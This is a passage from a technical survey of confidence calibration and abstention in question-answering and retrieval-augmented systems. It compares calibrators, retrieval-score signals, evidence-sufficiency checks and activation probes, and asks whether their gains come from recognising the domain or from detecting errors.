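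Si and colleagues found that a BERT-large classifier that reads the question, the passage and a candidate answer did better than their classifier with hand-made features. The BERT-large classifier raised exact match on Natural Questions from 35.2% to 37.6%, and on HotpotQA, an unseen domain, from 24.5% to 26.5%. The classifier with hand-made features reached 36.5% on Natural Questions but lowered exact match on HotpotQA to 21.8%.

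Answers improved in the new domain, but the confidence scores did not. With the BERT-large classifier, the gap in mean confidence between right and wrong answers widened from 0.11 to 0.18 on Natural Questions but narrowed from 0.08 to 0.06 on HotpotQA.

### Correcting the retriever and the reader together

Dhuliawala and colleagues start from a formula that covers both parts of the system. If $D$ is a set of retrieved passages, the probability that answer $a$ to question $q$ is right is

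$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_{D}P(D\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,D).$$

The first factor is the retriever's confidence and the second is the reader's. Each part's raw scores were divided by a number called a temperature before the softmax was applied, to correct these confidences. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The table gives the expected calibration error on Natural Questions for a reader that extracts spans and one that generates text.

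| Temperatures fitted | Extractive reader, % | Generative reader, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 55.1 |
| Reader only | 8.6 | 47.3 |
| Retriever and reader separately | 10.3 | 33.5 |
| Both together, on the final answer | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Separate fitting works badly because the retriever has poor labels to learn from. Nobody had marked which passages were relevant, so any passage containing the answer counted. If the question was who won a world cup and the answer was "England", a passage saying that the cup would be held in England would count as relevant. Fitting both temperatures to the final answer avoids these labels. But choosing ten passages is an all-or-nothing step, so small changes in the retriever's temperature usually have no effect that training can use. The researchers replaced that step with a smooth approximation during training.

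They also trained boosted trees to predict correctness from the raw scores. With the generative reader, the trees closed 46% of the gap in AURC between the uncorrected confidence and a perfect ranking, compared with 28% for the two temperatures. With the extractive reader, the temperatures closed slightly more of the gap than the trees, 18% compared with 15%. Unlike rescaling MaxProb, fitting two temperatures can change the ranking, because it changes how much the retriever's confidence counts relative to the reader's.

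Trees that take every passage's scores as inputs have more to learn as the number of passages grows. When the extractive reader received 50 passages instead of 10, the trees' calibration error rose from 3.0% to 5.1%, while the two-temperature calibrator's error stayed at about 3%.

### Retrieval scores as a warning

Many current systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which pairs a retriever with a large language model. Some discard passages whose similarity to the question falls below a fixed threshold, and popular toolkits make this easy. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested whether the highest similarity score predicts a correct answer. It used the 1,384 questions of BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document takes reasoning as well as matching topics. Each of 14 retrievers supplied five documents per question to the model Qwen3.6-27B, and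 GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Confidence score | AUROC | Accuracy at 10% coverage, % | At 25% coverage, % | At 50% coverage, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 0.513 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 64.5 |
| Gap between 1st and 25th similarity | 0.573 | 74.1 | 71.0 | 68.8 |

Accuracy was 63.5% with no abstention, and the highest similarity score was almost useless for deciding when to abstain. Retrievers learn to give high scores to text with similar meaning, so a document can score high because it is on topic, even if it fails a condition in the question. If many documents are equally close to the question, they all score high and the gap between the top score and the others is small. When one document fits the question, its score tends to be clearly higher than the rest.

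With the retriever Qwen2, using the highest similarity to choose which questions to answer was counterproductive. Accuracy was 39.1% on the 10% of questions with the highest scores, against 76.8% on the 10% with the largest gaps. With the retriever RaDeR, however, the highest similarity did better than the gap at 10% coverage.

The gap takes almost no extra computation because the retriever has already produced the scores. But its AUROC of 0.573 is weak, and using it to decide which questions to answer didn't reach 80% accuracy on average, even at 10% coverage. It was somewhat better at predicting whether a neural retriever had found any relevant document, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.65 on BRIGHT. Whether the language model answers correctly also depends on its existing knowledge and reading comprehension, so a score gap makes more sense as one of several inputs to a calibrator than as a replacement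 for one.

*AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) combines three inputs with fixed weights: 0.7 for the model's own certainty, 0.25 for the spread of the retrieval scores, and 0.05 for the similarity in meaning between the answer and the passages. Similarity received so little weight because it did not predict correctness for short answers, probably because a two-word answer has too little meaning to compare with several passages. Kamthan first treated a wide spread of scores as a bad sign, then reversed this after checking the results, which illustrates the risk of choosing weights by intuition. The study was small, with 200 questions per test, and AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.73.

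A system with retrieval can search for more evidence when it lacks confidence, before deciding whether to abstain. Kamthan's system retrieved five more passages whenever confidence was below 0.6, for at most three rounds. On TriviaQA, this raised the exact match of Claude Haiku from 35.5% to 40.0%. After the last round, 139 of the 200 answers had confidence above the threshold, and 57.6% of them were right. None of the other 61 matched the reference answer.

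Retrieval can also make an answer worse. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) trained a probe of the language model's internal state to predict whether retrieved text would help with a question. Using retrieval only when such predictions indicated it would help gave better answers than using it every time.

### Do the passages support the answer?

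A more direct approach is to check the answer against the passages. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) does this one passage at a time. The base model answers each training question from a single passage, a language model grades the answer, and a predictor learns how useful each passage is to that base model. In use, the highest passage score becomes the confidence in the answer. This suits questions that can be answered from one passage, but a passage with half the required facts could still get a high score.

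Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, therefore judge the passages as a set. Their calibrator works in three steps:

1. A fine-tuned transformer reads the question, the answer and one passage, and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither.
2. The system summarises these estimates over all passages. The features include the strongest support, the strongest refutation, how much the passages disagree, and how uncertain the retrieval was.
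3. Logistic regression uses the features to classify the evidence as supporting the answer, refuting it or being insufficient. The confidence score is the probability of support minus a penalty for uncertainty.

They tested it on 4,026 examples built from 900 HotpotQA questions. Some examples kept all the required evidence, and others lost part or all of it. In another group, they changed the answer so that the evidence contradicted it. "Risk" in the table is the share of accepted answers that the evidence doesn't support.

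| Method | Risk at 30% coverage, % | At 50% coverage, % | At 70% coverage, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest passage decides | 31.8 | 40.5 | 53.4 |
| Average over passages | 25.9 | 37.8 | 53.5 |
| SURE-RAG | 16.4 | 36.0 | 54.6 |

The advantage disappears at 70% coverage, but little advantage was possible there in this test. The figures suggest that the evidence supported about a third of the answers, in which case even a perfect ranking would have a risk of just over 50% at that coverage.

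SURE-RAG's performance depends partly on retrieval scores that came from the way the researchers built the examples, and a real system wouldn't have them. Without these scores, the average F1 over the three classes fell from 0.895 to 0.837, and replacing them with scores from an ordinary keyword search gave 0.835. A single transformer that read all the passages together reached 0.889. Removing the measures of disagreement or conflict between passages made no difference or slightly improved the result, so this experiment gives no evidence that agreement among passages is a useful feature.

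An answer can also be correct without being supported by the evidence. When the researchers removed part of the evidence, the answer was still correct, but the benchmark counts accepting it as an error. A calibrator trained on these labels would withhold correct answers that the base model knew from memory.

### Is the evidence sufficient?

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer, even if that information is false. This definition doesn't depend on the model's answer. For the question of which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

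Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. For abstention, the researchers used FLAMe, a cheaper model that was 88% accurate.

Abstaining whenever the evidence is insufficient would discard many correct answers. The stronger models of 2024 were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient evidence. Often they could answer without the text, and sometimes the text supplied the one fact they lacked. Models also made mistakes when the evidence was sufficient, for instance by failing to combine two facts.

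Letting the language model decide when to abstain didn't work well either, because retrieved text made models abstain less often. In one comparison, retrieval reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate from 84% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. When the evidence was insufficient, every model often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

Joren and colleagues therefore trained a very small calibrator, a logistic regression with two inputs. One is the model's own estimate $c$ that its answer is right, and the other is a label $s$, which is 1 for sufficient evidence and 0 otherwise. The probability $p$ of a correct answer follows

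$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_0+w_1c+w_2s.$$

Sufficient evidence thus counts as much as an increase of $w_2/w_1$ in the model's own confidence. The calibrator does not change the ranking among questions with the same label.

On HotpotQA, adding the label raised accuracy on answered questions by more than 10 points for Gemma 27B at the strictest thresholds, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. On Musique, whose questions require two to four linked facts, Gemma answered 18.4% correctly. The label's weight in the regression was zero in that case, and the calibrator did no better than the model's confidence alone.

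The comparison is only with self-rated confidence, so it doesn't show how much the label would add to a calibrator that already used token probabilities, retrieval scores or the text of the answer.

### Tests on unseen domains

Few of these methods have faced a domain they weren't fitted to.

| Study | Fitted on | Test on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Natural Questions | None |
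| Si and colleagues, temperature with joint normalisation | Natural Questions | Calibration error 4.0% on Natural Questions, 6.4% on TriviaQA, 12.5% on HotpotQA, 12.4% on SQuAD |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Natural Questions | AURC stayed roughly steady as the share of TriviaQA questions rose; boosted trees did best |
| Joren and colleagues | Apparently each dataset separately | None reported |
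| Qiu and colleagues | Altered HotpotQA examples | F1 for detecting bad answers on HaluBench was 0.33, against 0.74 for GPT-4o |
| Holdcroft and colleagues | No training | 28 datasets for finding a relevant document, but only BRIGHT for correct answers |

None of these studies trained a calibrator on a known outside domain and tested it on a third domain, so they don't show whether the 2020 method works for systems that retrieve their own evidence.

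The clearest negative result is SURE-RAG's failure on HaluBench, a collection of natural answers labelled for whether they contain unsupported claims. Even averaging the same transformer's judgements or taking the strongest one did better, with an F1 of up to 0.49. The features that helped on artificially altered evidence therefore hurt performance on natural answers, which were also longer and had different labels.

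The steady AURC on TriviaQA is encouraging, especially as the calibrators had seen no outside examples, but TriviaQA may be an easy case. Si's reader, also trained on Natural Questions, was about as accurate on TriviaQA (33.6%) as on Natural Questions (32.9%), but much less accurate on SQuAD (12.4%). A SQuAD question such as "When did Edward return?" makes sense only with its passage, so a retriever has almost nothing to search for. Mixing in SQuAD questions would be a harder test of whether a calibrator can detect failed searches.

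## Does the calibrator detect wrong answers, or only recognise the domain?

The 2020 calibrator improved on MaxProb mostly by recognising the domain. It lowered the scores of unfamiliar questions as a group, but within either SQuAD or the unseen dataset, it ranked answers only about as well as MaxProb. Some later calibrators with richer inputs do better within a domain, but most published scores measure error detection and domain recognition together.

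A calibrator can reasonably lower its confidence on a whole domain. If users ask a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, and the base model does worse on the unfamiliar ones, the system should answer fewer of them. But the benefit depends on the mixture, and it disappears when all the questions come from one domain.

### How a score can improve without better ranking inside a domain

This example uses 200 test questions, 50 in each of four groups. Kamath and colleagues measured the accuracies at a MaxProb of 0.6, but those at 0.9 are invented.

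| | MaxProb 0.9 | MaxProb 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Source domain | 95% right | 80% right |
| Unseen domain | 75% right | 45% right |

MaxProb treats the two rows alike. The system first answers the 100 questions in the left column, of which 85% are right. It can then answer about 29 questions from the right column, where 62.5% are right, before overall accuracy falls to 80%, which gives a coverage of 64%.

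A calibrator that could tell the domains apart would answer the groups in order of accuracy: 95%, 80%, 75%, 45%. The first three groups contain 150 questions with 83% right, and the system can add about 14 from the last. Coverage rises by 18 points to 82%, entirely because the calibrator compares questions across domains. Within each domain, questions with confidence 0.9 still come before those with 0.6, as they did with MaxProb.

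### An outlier detector as a test

If recognising the domain were enough, a model trained only to do that should perform as well as the calibrator. Kamath and colleagues trained such a model with the same type of random forest, the same seven features and the same mixture of SQuAD and known outside questions. They changed only the labels, which marked where each question came from instead of whether the answer was right. Their confidence score was the forest's probability that a question came from SQuAD.

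The last row of the table is a calculation from the base model's accuracy on each dataset. It shows how a score would perform if it always identified the domain correctly but ordered questions at random within each domain.

| Confidence score | AURC (×100) | Coverage at 80% accuracy, % | Coverage at 90% accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 24.2 | 37.9 | 14.3 |
| MaxProb | 20.5 | 48.2 | 21.1 |
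| Mixed calibrator | 18.5 | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Perfect knowledge of the domain, nothing else | 25.5 | 51 | 0 |

The outlier detector did worse than MaxProb on every measure, so the calibrator was not just an outlier detector. But this is weaker evidence against the broader worry that the calibrator only recognises the domain. The detector evidently misjudged the domain of many questions, since a perfect one would have reached 51% coverage at 80% accuracy. The calibrator also had MaxProb among its inputs, and in the worked example the large gain came from using MaxProb and the domain together, which the outlier detector was not trained to do.

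### Ranking within each half of the mixture

At 80% overall accuracy, the mixed calibrator in the 2020 paper answered more questions than MaxProb, but almost all of the extra questions were from SQuAD. As a result, the unseen domain made up 32% of the answered questions, compared with 38% for MaxProb.

The published figures for 80% and 90% accuracy also give points on MaxProb's curve of accuracy against coverage for each half of the test set. The last column below uses linear interpolation between the known points to estimate how accurate MaxProb would have been on each half if it had answered the same share of questions as the calibrator did.

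| Half of the test set | Share of it answered, % | Calibrator's accuracy, % | MaxProb's estimated accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 46 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| SQuAD | 76 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Unseen domain | 13 | 72.3 | 71.8 |
| Unseen domain | 36 | 59.6 | 58.4 |

The calibrator is never more than 1.3 points ahead of MaxProb. Its largest lead, in the second row, is probably overstated, because MaxProb's accuracy on SQuAD falls faster towards the end of the curve, which makes a straight-line estimate of that accuracy too low.

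MaxProb with a separate threshold for each domain could match the calibrator. Suppose a system answered every SQuAD question and the 13.5% of unseen questions with the highest MaxProb. It would get about 81% of the SQuAD questions right and 71% of the unseen ones it answered, for 56.8% coverage at 79.8% accuracy. The calibrator had 56.1% coverage at 80% accuracy. For a 90% accuracy target, the system could skip the unseen questions and answer the 59% of SQuAD questions with the highest MaxProb. It would then have 29.7% coverage at 92% accuracy, compared with the calibrator's 29.4% at 90%.

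These calculations are approximate because the published figures are averages over 20 pairs of datasets. They also assume that the system knows which domain each question came from, which a real system doesn't. The calibrator performed about as well without that label on domains it wasn't trained on, which is useful, but this required no new ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The calibrator can do this without identifying the dataset if it learns that the same MaxProb is a weaker sign of a right answer in some kinds of case than in others. Passage length, its most valuable input after the probabilities, differs greatly between domains and so can roughly indicate the domain. In the check that accepted only one reference answer per question, the calibrator's scores, unlike MaxProb, matched the actual rate of right answers almost perfectly on both SQuAD and unseen questions. A single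 threshold works much better when a given score corresponds to the same chance of a right answer in both domains.

### Tests that contain only one domain

Recognising the domain can't help if every test question comes from the same one. That fits the experiment with different mixtures, in which the calibrator's advantage nearly disappeared when the questions were all in-domain or all out-of-domain. On out-of-domain questions, MaxProb ranked answers far from perfectly, and the calibrator did little better. Kamath and colleagues concluded that MaxProb performs well when all questions come from one domain, which overstates its performance on out-of-domain questions.

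Varshney and colleagues scored a random forest on each dataset separately, and it also barely improved on MaxProb. If their base model was about as accurate as the one in the 2020 experiments, a perfect ranking would have had an AURC of about 1.9 on SQuAD and 26.1 on the outside datasets. On that assumption, the forest closed roughly 12% of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect ranking on SQuAD and 4% on the outside datasets, compared with 19% for the mixed calibrator on the 2020 mixtures. The forest was trained only on SQuAD, which may have limited its improvement on the outside datasets.

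Richer features do somewhat better. Ye and Durrett's calibrators with attribution features beat MaxProb by 2.0 points on TriviaQA and 2.5 on HotpotQA when trained on labels from the same dataset, and by about 1.2 points when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Each test used a single dataset, so these gains can't come from recognising the domain, and the calibrators must have detected some wrong answers that MaxProb missed. The gains are small, however, and Zhang and colleagues got results close to chance on adversarial SQuAD when they trained on ordinary questions.

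Zhang and colleagues also plotted their embeddings of questions and passages from SQuAD and HotpotQA using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. A straight line separated the two datasets almost completely, but right and wrong answers overlapped. The method yields at most one direction fewer than the number of groups, so a plot with two axes needs at least three groups. They had probably labelled the four combinations of dataset and correctness. If so, the directions were also chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones, and still didn't separate them cleanly. A calibrator that uses these embeddings will learn the domain much more easily than correctness. It could still learn more than the domain, because the plot reduces each embedding from 768 numbers to two.

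### Wrong labels and withheld answers

Some of the calibrator's apparent failures in the unseen domain were grading errors. Kamath and colleagues read confident TriviaQA answers that had been marked wrong and found most of them acceptable. The calibrator was therefore right to trust many of those answers, and the base model's real accuracy on the TriviaQA questions it answered was higher than the published figure.

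Grading by exact match can also lead a calibrator to score a whole domain too low. If exact match rejects good answers more often in one dataset than in another, the training labels make the first dataset look harder than it is. A calibrator that lowers all its scores for that dataset will then do well on a test graded by exact match, but it will withhold good answers from users.

The correct answers that the system withheld are harder to interpret. On TriviaQA, 16% of the sampled cases contained phrases that would be unusual in SQuAD or NewsQA, the two datasets used to train that calibrator. One passage used "said bye bye" to mean "banned". The forest did not take the words as input, so an unusual phrase could affect its score only by changing the base model's probabilities. Kamath and colleagues also note that many of these cases require following long chains of references, which neither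 training dataset contains. In such cases the system abstained because the text differed from its training data, even though the answer was correct.

### Question-side shortcuts in language models

A calibrator can also lower its scores for groups of predictions that are not defined by domain. In Varshney and colleagues' experiments, a forest almost halved AURC on one dataset, largely by lowering its scores for every prediction of "neutral". In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) looked for such effects in predictors that estimate, before a large language model answers a factual question, whether it will be right.

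They describe several properties of questions that give away the likely result:

- **Subject area.** On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3-8B gets nearly everything right for some kinds of fact and nearly everything wrong for others.
- **Question type.** On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, it gets 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those that ask for a number.
- **Incomplete answer keys.** One ParaRel question asks for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work and accepts only "physics", though he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn that answers about fields of work usually count as wrong.
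- **Time.** Questions such as "How old is Barack Obama?" are hard for a model whose knowledge stops at a fixed date.

To measure the total effect, Seo and colleagues trained a predictor that had no access to Llama's internal state. Sentence-BERT, a separate network with 22.7 million parameters, turned each question into a vector, and a small classifier learned to predict from these vectors which questions Llama got right. A network this small stores few facts, so it should capture little beyond a question's topic and form. Seo and colleagues call this predictor's score the approximate question-side effect. Subtracting it from the score of a probe on Llama's hidden states gives a rough estimate of how much of the probe's score comes from the model itself.

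Predictions from the question alone had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Seo and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts from four of them. For ParaRel and Explain, which asks for a description of a person or thing, they tested on subject areas absent from the training data. For HotpotQA, they dropped comparison questions, which offer two options or ask for yes or no. For Mintaka, they separated the subject areas and dropped yes-or-no and number questions. The table gives AUROCs before and after these changes.

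| Dataset | Question alone | Probe on Llama-3-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 → 0.58 | 0.89 → 0.70 | 0.06 → 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.81 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.11 |
| Explain | 0.69 → 0.62 | 0.85 → 0.69 | 0.15 → 0.07 |

The ParaRel results show most clearly that much of the probe's original score came from recognising which kinds of fact Llama tends to get wrong. The probe first scored 0.89, where chance is 0.5, and a predictor that saw only the question scored 0.83. On new subject areas, the question-only predictor scored 0.58 and the probe 0.71.

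The probe did keep an advantage over the question on all four datasets, so it also used something specific to the model's state. Seo and colleagues say that this part grows once the shortcuts are gone. The table supports that for ParaRel and HotpotQA, but the difference hardly changes for Mintaka and halves for Explain. (Their own differences for the original Mintaka and HotpotQA are 0.09 and 0.12, apparently because they subtracted figures that belong to another dataset, HaluEval.)

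A confidence score that could carry less information about the question transferred better to new subject areas. Llama was told to answer in one word, and the score was the average of the highest probabilities for its first token. On ParaRel, this score's AUROC was only 0.69 on the original data but 0.73 on new subject areas, where it was slightly above the probe's.

The subtraction is only approximate, because AUROCs aren't additive and subtracting them can't cleanly separate overlapping sources of information. The question-only predictor also learned from Llama's record of right and wrong answers, so it has some information about which topics Llama is weak on. That information is useful to a developer as long as the topics stay the same. Seo and colleagues also studied only predictions made before the model answers. A calibrator that uses the answer can detect errors that none of these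 predictors could.

Testing predictors on new datasets is a second way to separate the two kinds of information. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained both kinds of predictor on TriviaQA for six language models. One used a text embedding of the question from an outside model, and the other used a single direction in the language model's internal activations. The averages over the six models are as follows.

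| Test questions | Question embedding, AUROC | Internal direction, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The question embedding did better than the internal direction on familiar data but worse on the other three factual datasets. Each of those covers one narrow topic in one fixed form, so recognising the topic or type of question barely helps prediction there. The internal direction must therefore reflect something closer to whether the model has learned the particular fact. Both predictors did poorly on school mathematics.

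### Confident errors within a domain

Even a calibrator that ignores the domain has to detect errors that look like right answers. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created such errors deliberately. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on texts about half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. This mimics real patterns, such as surnames ending in "-kov" being common among people born in Russia.

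When $\rho$ was 0, some detectors could tell the model's false answers from its true ones. At 0.9, most of them failed, including perplexity, attention scores and a probe of the hidden states. The model had learned to guess from the surname, so it was confident about people it knew nothing about. All the questions had the same form and subject, so the detectors could not have relied on differences between domains.

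Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the factual questions of SimpleQA. They measured how often the things named in the question and the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles, then sorted the questions into five groups by this overlap. As overlap increased, every detector became worse at identifying wrong answers from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. In the highest group, most detectors were barely better than chance. Overlap is only a proxy for a misleading association, because things that are correctly linked also tend to appear together. But the result suggests that gains within a domain are so small because a model's internal signals often look the same for the remaining high-confidence errors as for correct answers.

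### Tests that would separate the two abilities

AUROC splits neatly into the two parts. It compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and each pair comes either from the same group or from different groups. If $\lambda$ is the share of pairs from the same group, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) states this formula for repeated attempts at the same problem, but it applies equally when the groups are domains. In the 200-question example, about 45% of the pairs lie within a domain. Switching from MaxProb to the order by group accuracy raises the pooled AUROC from 0.65 to 0.75. The within-domain AUROC stays at 0.66, while the between-domain AUROC rises from 0.63 to 0.82.

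Recent studies that applied this kind of split found large differences. Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning whether it will solve a mathematics problem. After four tokens, its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its AUROC among attempts at the same problem was 0.496, so the probe had detected how hard the problem was and nothing measurable about the attempt. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that one confidence score had an AUROC of 0.801 when comparing answers to different questions and 0.583 when comparing answers to the same question. Pairs from different questions made up 99% of the total, so the pooled AUROC of 0.799 barely reflected the weaker result. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found that facts about the task alone predicted AI agents' failures with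 a pooled AUROC of 0.826. A score based on each task's known difficulty reached 0.945, although it can't distinguish two runs of the same task.

A system that gives one answer per question has to predict which questions it will get wrong, not rank several answers to the same question. Grouping a calibrator's results by domain is therefore more useful than grouping them by question. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, report AUROC separately for audio, image and mixed questions and average the results. They give pooled results only in an appendix and don't use them as a summary.

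The most direct test of the 2020 calibrator would be to compare its AURC with MaxProb's within SQuAD and within each unseen dataset. Kamath and colleagues released their code and data, so this needs no new experiment. It would also be useful to add a baseline that has both MaxProb and the true domain label. If a calibrator can't beat that baseline on a mixture of domains, its advantage over plain MaxProb isn't evidence that it detects individual errors.

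Another option is to match the domains by choosing questions so that, at each level of MaxProb, the base model is equally accurate in both. Matching overall accuracy isn't enough, because a MaxProb of 0.6 could still correspond to different accuracies in the two domains. With accuracy matched at each level, knowing the domain would add nothing to MaxProb, so any remaining gain would have to come from finding wrong answers within a domain. The sample would no longer resemble what users ask, so it could replace the ordinary mixture only for this purpose.

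It would also help to test the opposite case, an unfamiliar domain where the base model is more accurate than on the source domain. All five outside datasets used in 2020 were much harder than SQuAD for the base model, so lowering the scores of unfamiliar questions always helped. On an easy unfamiliar domain, a calibrator that had learned only to lower those scores would withhold good answers and could do worse than MaxProb.

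## Do calibrators built on a language model's internal states transfer to new domains?

A probe trained on a single dataset usually transfers badly, and on some new datasets it generally ranks wrong answers above correct ones. Training on several datasets can greatly improve transfer, at least for recent models. However, the experiments with the largest gains tested probes on answers that researchers supplied, and limited evidence suggests that probes do worse on answers the model wrote itself.

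### Training a probe

A probe used as a calibrator predicts from a language model's activations whether its answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained theirs in these steps:

1. Give the model a set of questions and let it answer freely.
2. Compare each answer with the reference answer and label it right or wrong.
3. Record the activation vector $h$ at one layer and one token of each response.
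4. Fit a linear classifier to the vectors and labels.
5. Repeat this for other layers and keep the one that works best on validation questions.

With logistic regression, the usual choice, the probability of a right answer is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Only $w\cdot h$ affects the ranking, so the probe has in effect learned one direction in the space of activations.

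A probe's performance depends a lot on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the useful token is the last one in "Hartford". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe had an AUROC of 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer and 0.71 at the last token of the whole response. The best score based on the model's outputs had an AUROC of 0.75. The system needs a second step to find the exact answer in the response, and Orgad and colleagues used another language model for this.

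Probes are the current form of the embedding-based calibrators of 2021, but they usually use the activations at a single token in a middle or late layer instead of averaging over the whole input. They add almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. They also need few labels. In *The Confidence Manifold*, a classifier for Qwen2-7B that only compared each answer's activations with the averages for right and wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.87 with 100 labels and 0.91 with 400.

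### Probes trained on one dataset

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe for Llama-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly but only 54% of answers in eight other datasets, where guessing would get 50%. The model was right 63% of the time on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets when asked directly whether each answer was correct.

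Orgad and colleagues tested whether probes transfer between ten datasets. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal for correctness, because the lowest output score among the answer's tokens, which needs no training, usually did about as well. The test also favored the probes by using the layer and token that suited the test dataset and by counting an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, on the grounds that the signal was only reversed. A deployed system could not detect that its scores should be reversed.

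The probes did beat the output scores when transferred between some tasks that need similar skills. One group of such tasks, made up of TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, requires recalling facts. Another group relies on common sense and includes tasks such as working out what a pronoun refers to.

The results also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved correctness probes between three datasets without retraining them. The probe for Llama was more accurate than always guessing the more common class, by 18.9 points on the original dataset and 15.2 points on the others. The probes for Gemma and Qwen fell below that baseline on average.

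The most negative results come from Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth, where the task is to find claims that the supplied text doesn't support, and tested them on SQuAD. For Llama-2-7B, the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55.

The detectors' better scores on RAGTruth itself came largely from recognising the task. Llama-2-7B made unsupported claims in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, but in only 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flagged every text written from structured data, and nothing else, had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for the leading detector, ReDeEP. ReDeEP's token-level version scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 within the three tasks. The structured data was in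 JSON format, and a probe could identify those prompts perfectly.

RAGTruth mixes three tasks, so mixing tasks does not by itself guarantee transfer. The more successful experiments below used roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers from every dataset, so a probe couldn't score better by recognising which dataset an answer came from.

### Training on several datasets

The main test by Liu and colleagues is the closest counterpart to the 2020 mixing experiment. They trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 tasks and tested them on eight datasets from three other tasks: answering short questions, summarising, and completing sentences or stories. Logistic regression probes reached 69% accuracy, up from 54% when trained on TruthfulQA alone. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the model's average internal states for right and wrong answers, reached 70%. Asking the model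 directly was 65% accurate.

Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks, but ten examples per dataset, roughly 400 labelled answers in total, worked about as well as 800 per dataset. Fine-tuning the whole model reached 78% accuracy on the same unseen tasks, but with only one training task it transferred worse than the probe.

*The Confidence Manifold* used fewer datasets. It trained the single-source probes on TruthfulQA, and trained the joint probes on three datasets and tested them on a fourth. The table gives the average AUROC on SciQ (science exam questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (factual claims to verify). The last column averages the paper's separate results for probes trained on the test dataset itself. Those probes used eight dimensions of the activations instead of five.

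| Model | TruthfulQA only | Three other datasets | Test dataset itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Joint training brings Qwen2-7B almost to the level of a probe trained on the test data, but does little for the GPT-2 models. The difference could be due to model size or to instruction tuning. The experiment can't separate the two, because all the models with fewer than a billion parameters are base models and all the larger ones are instruction-tuned.

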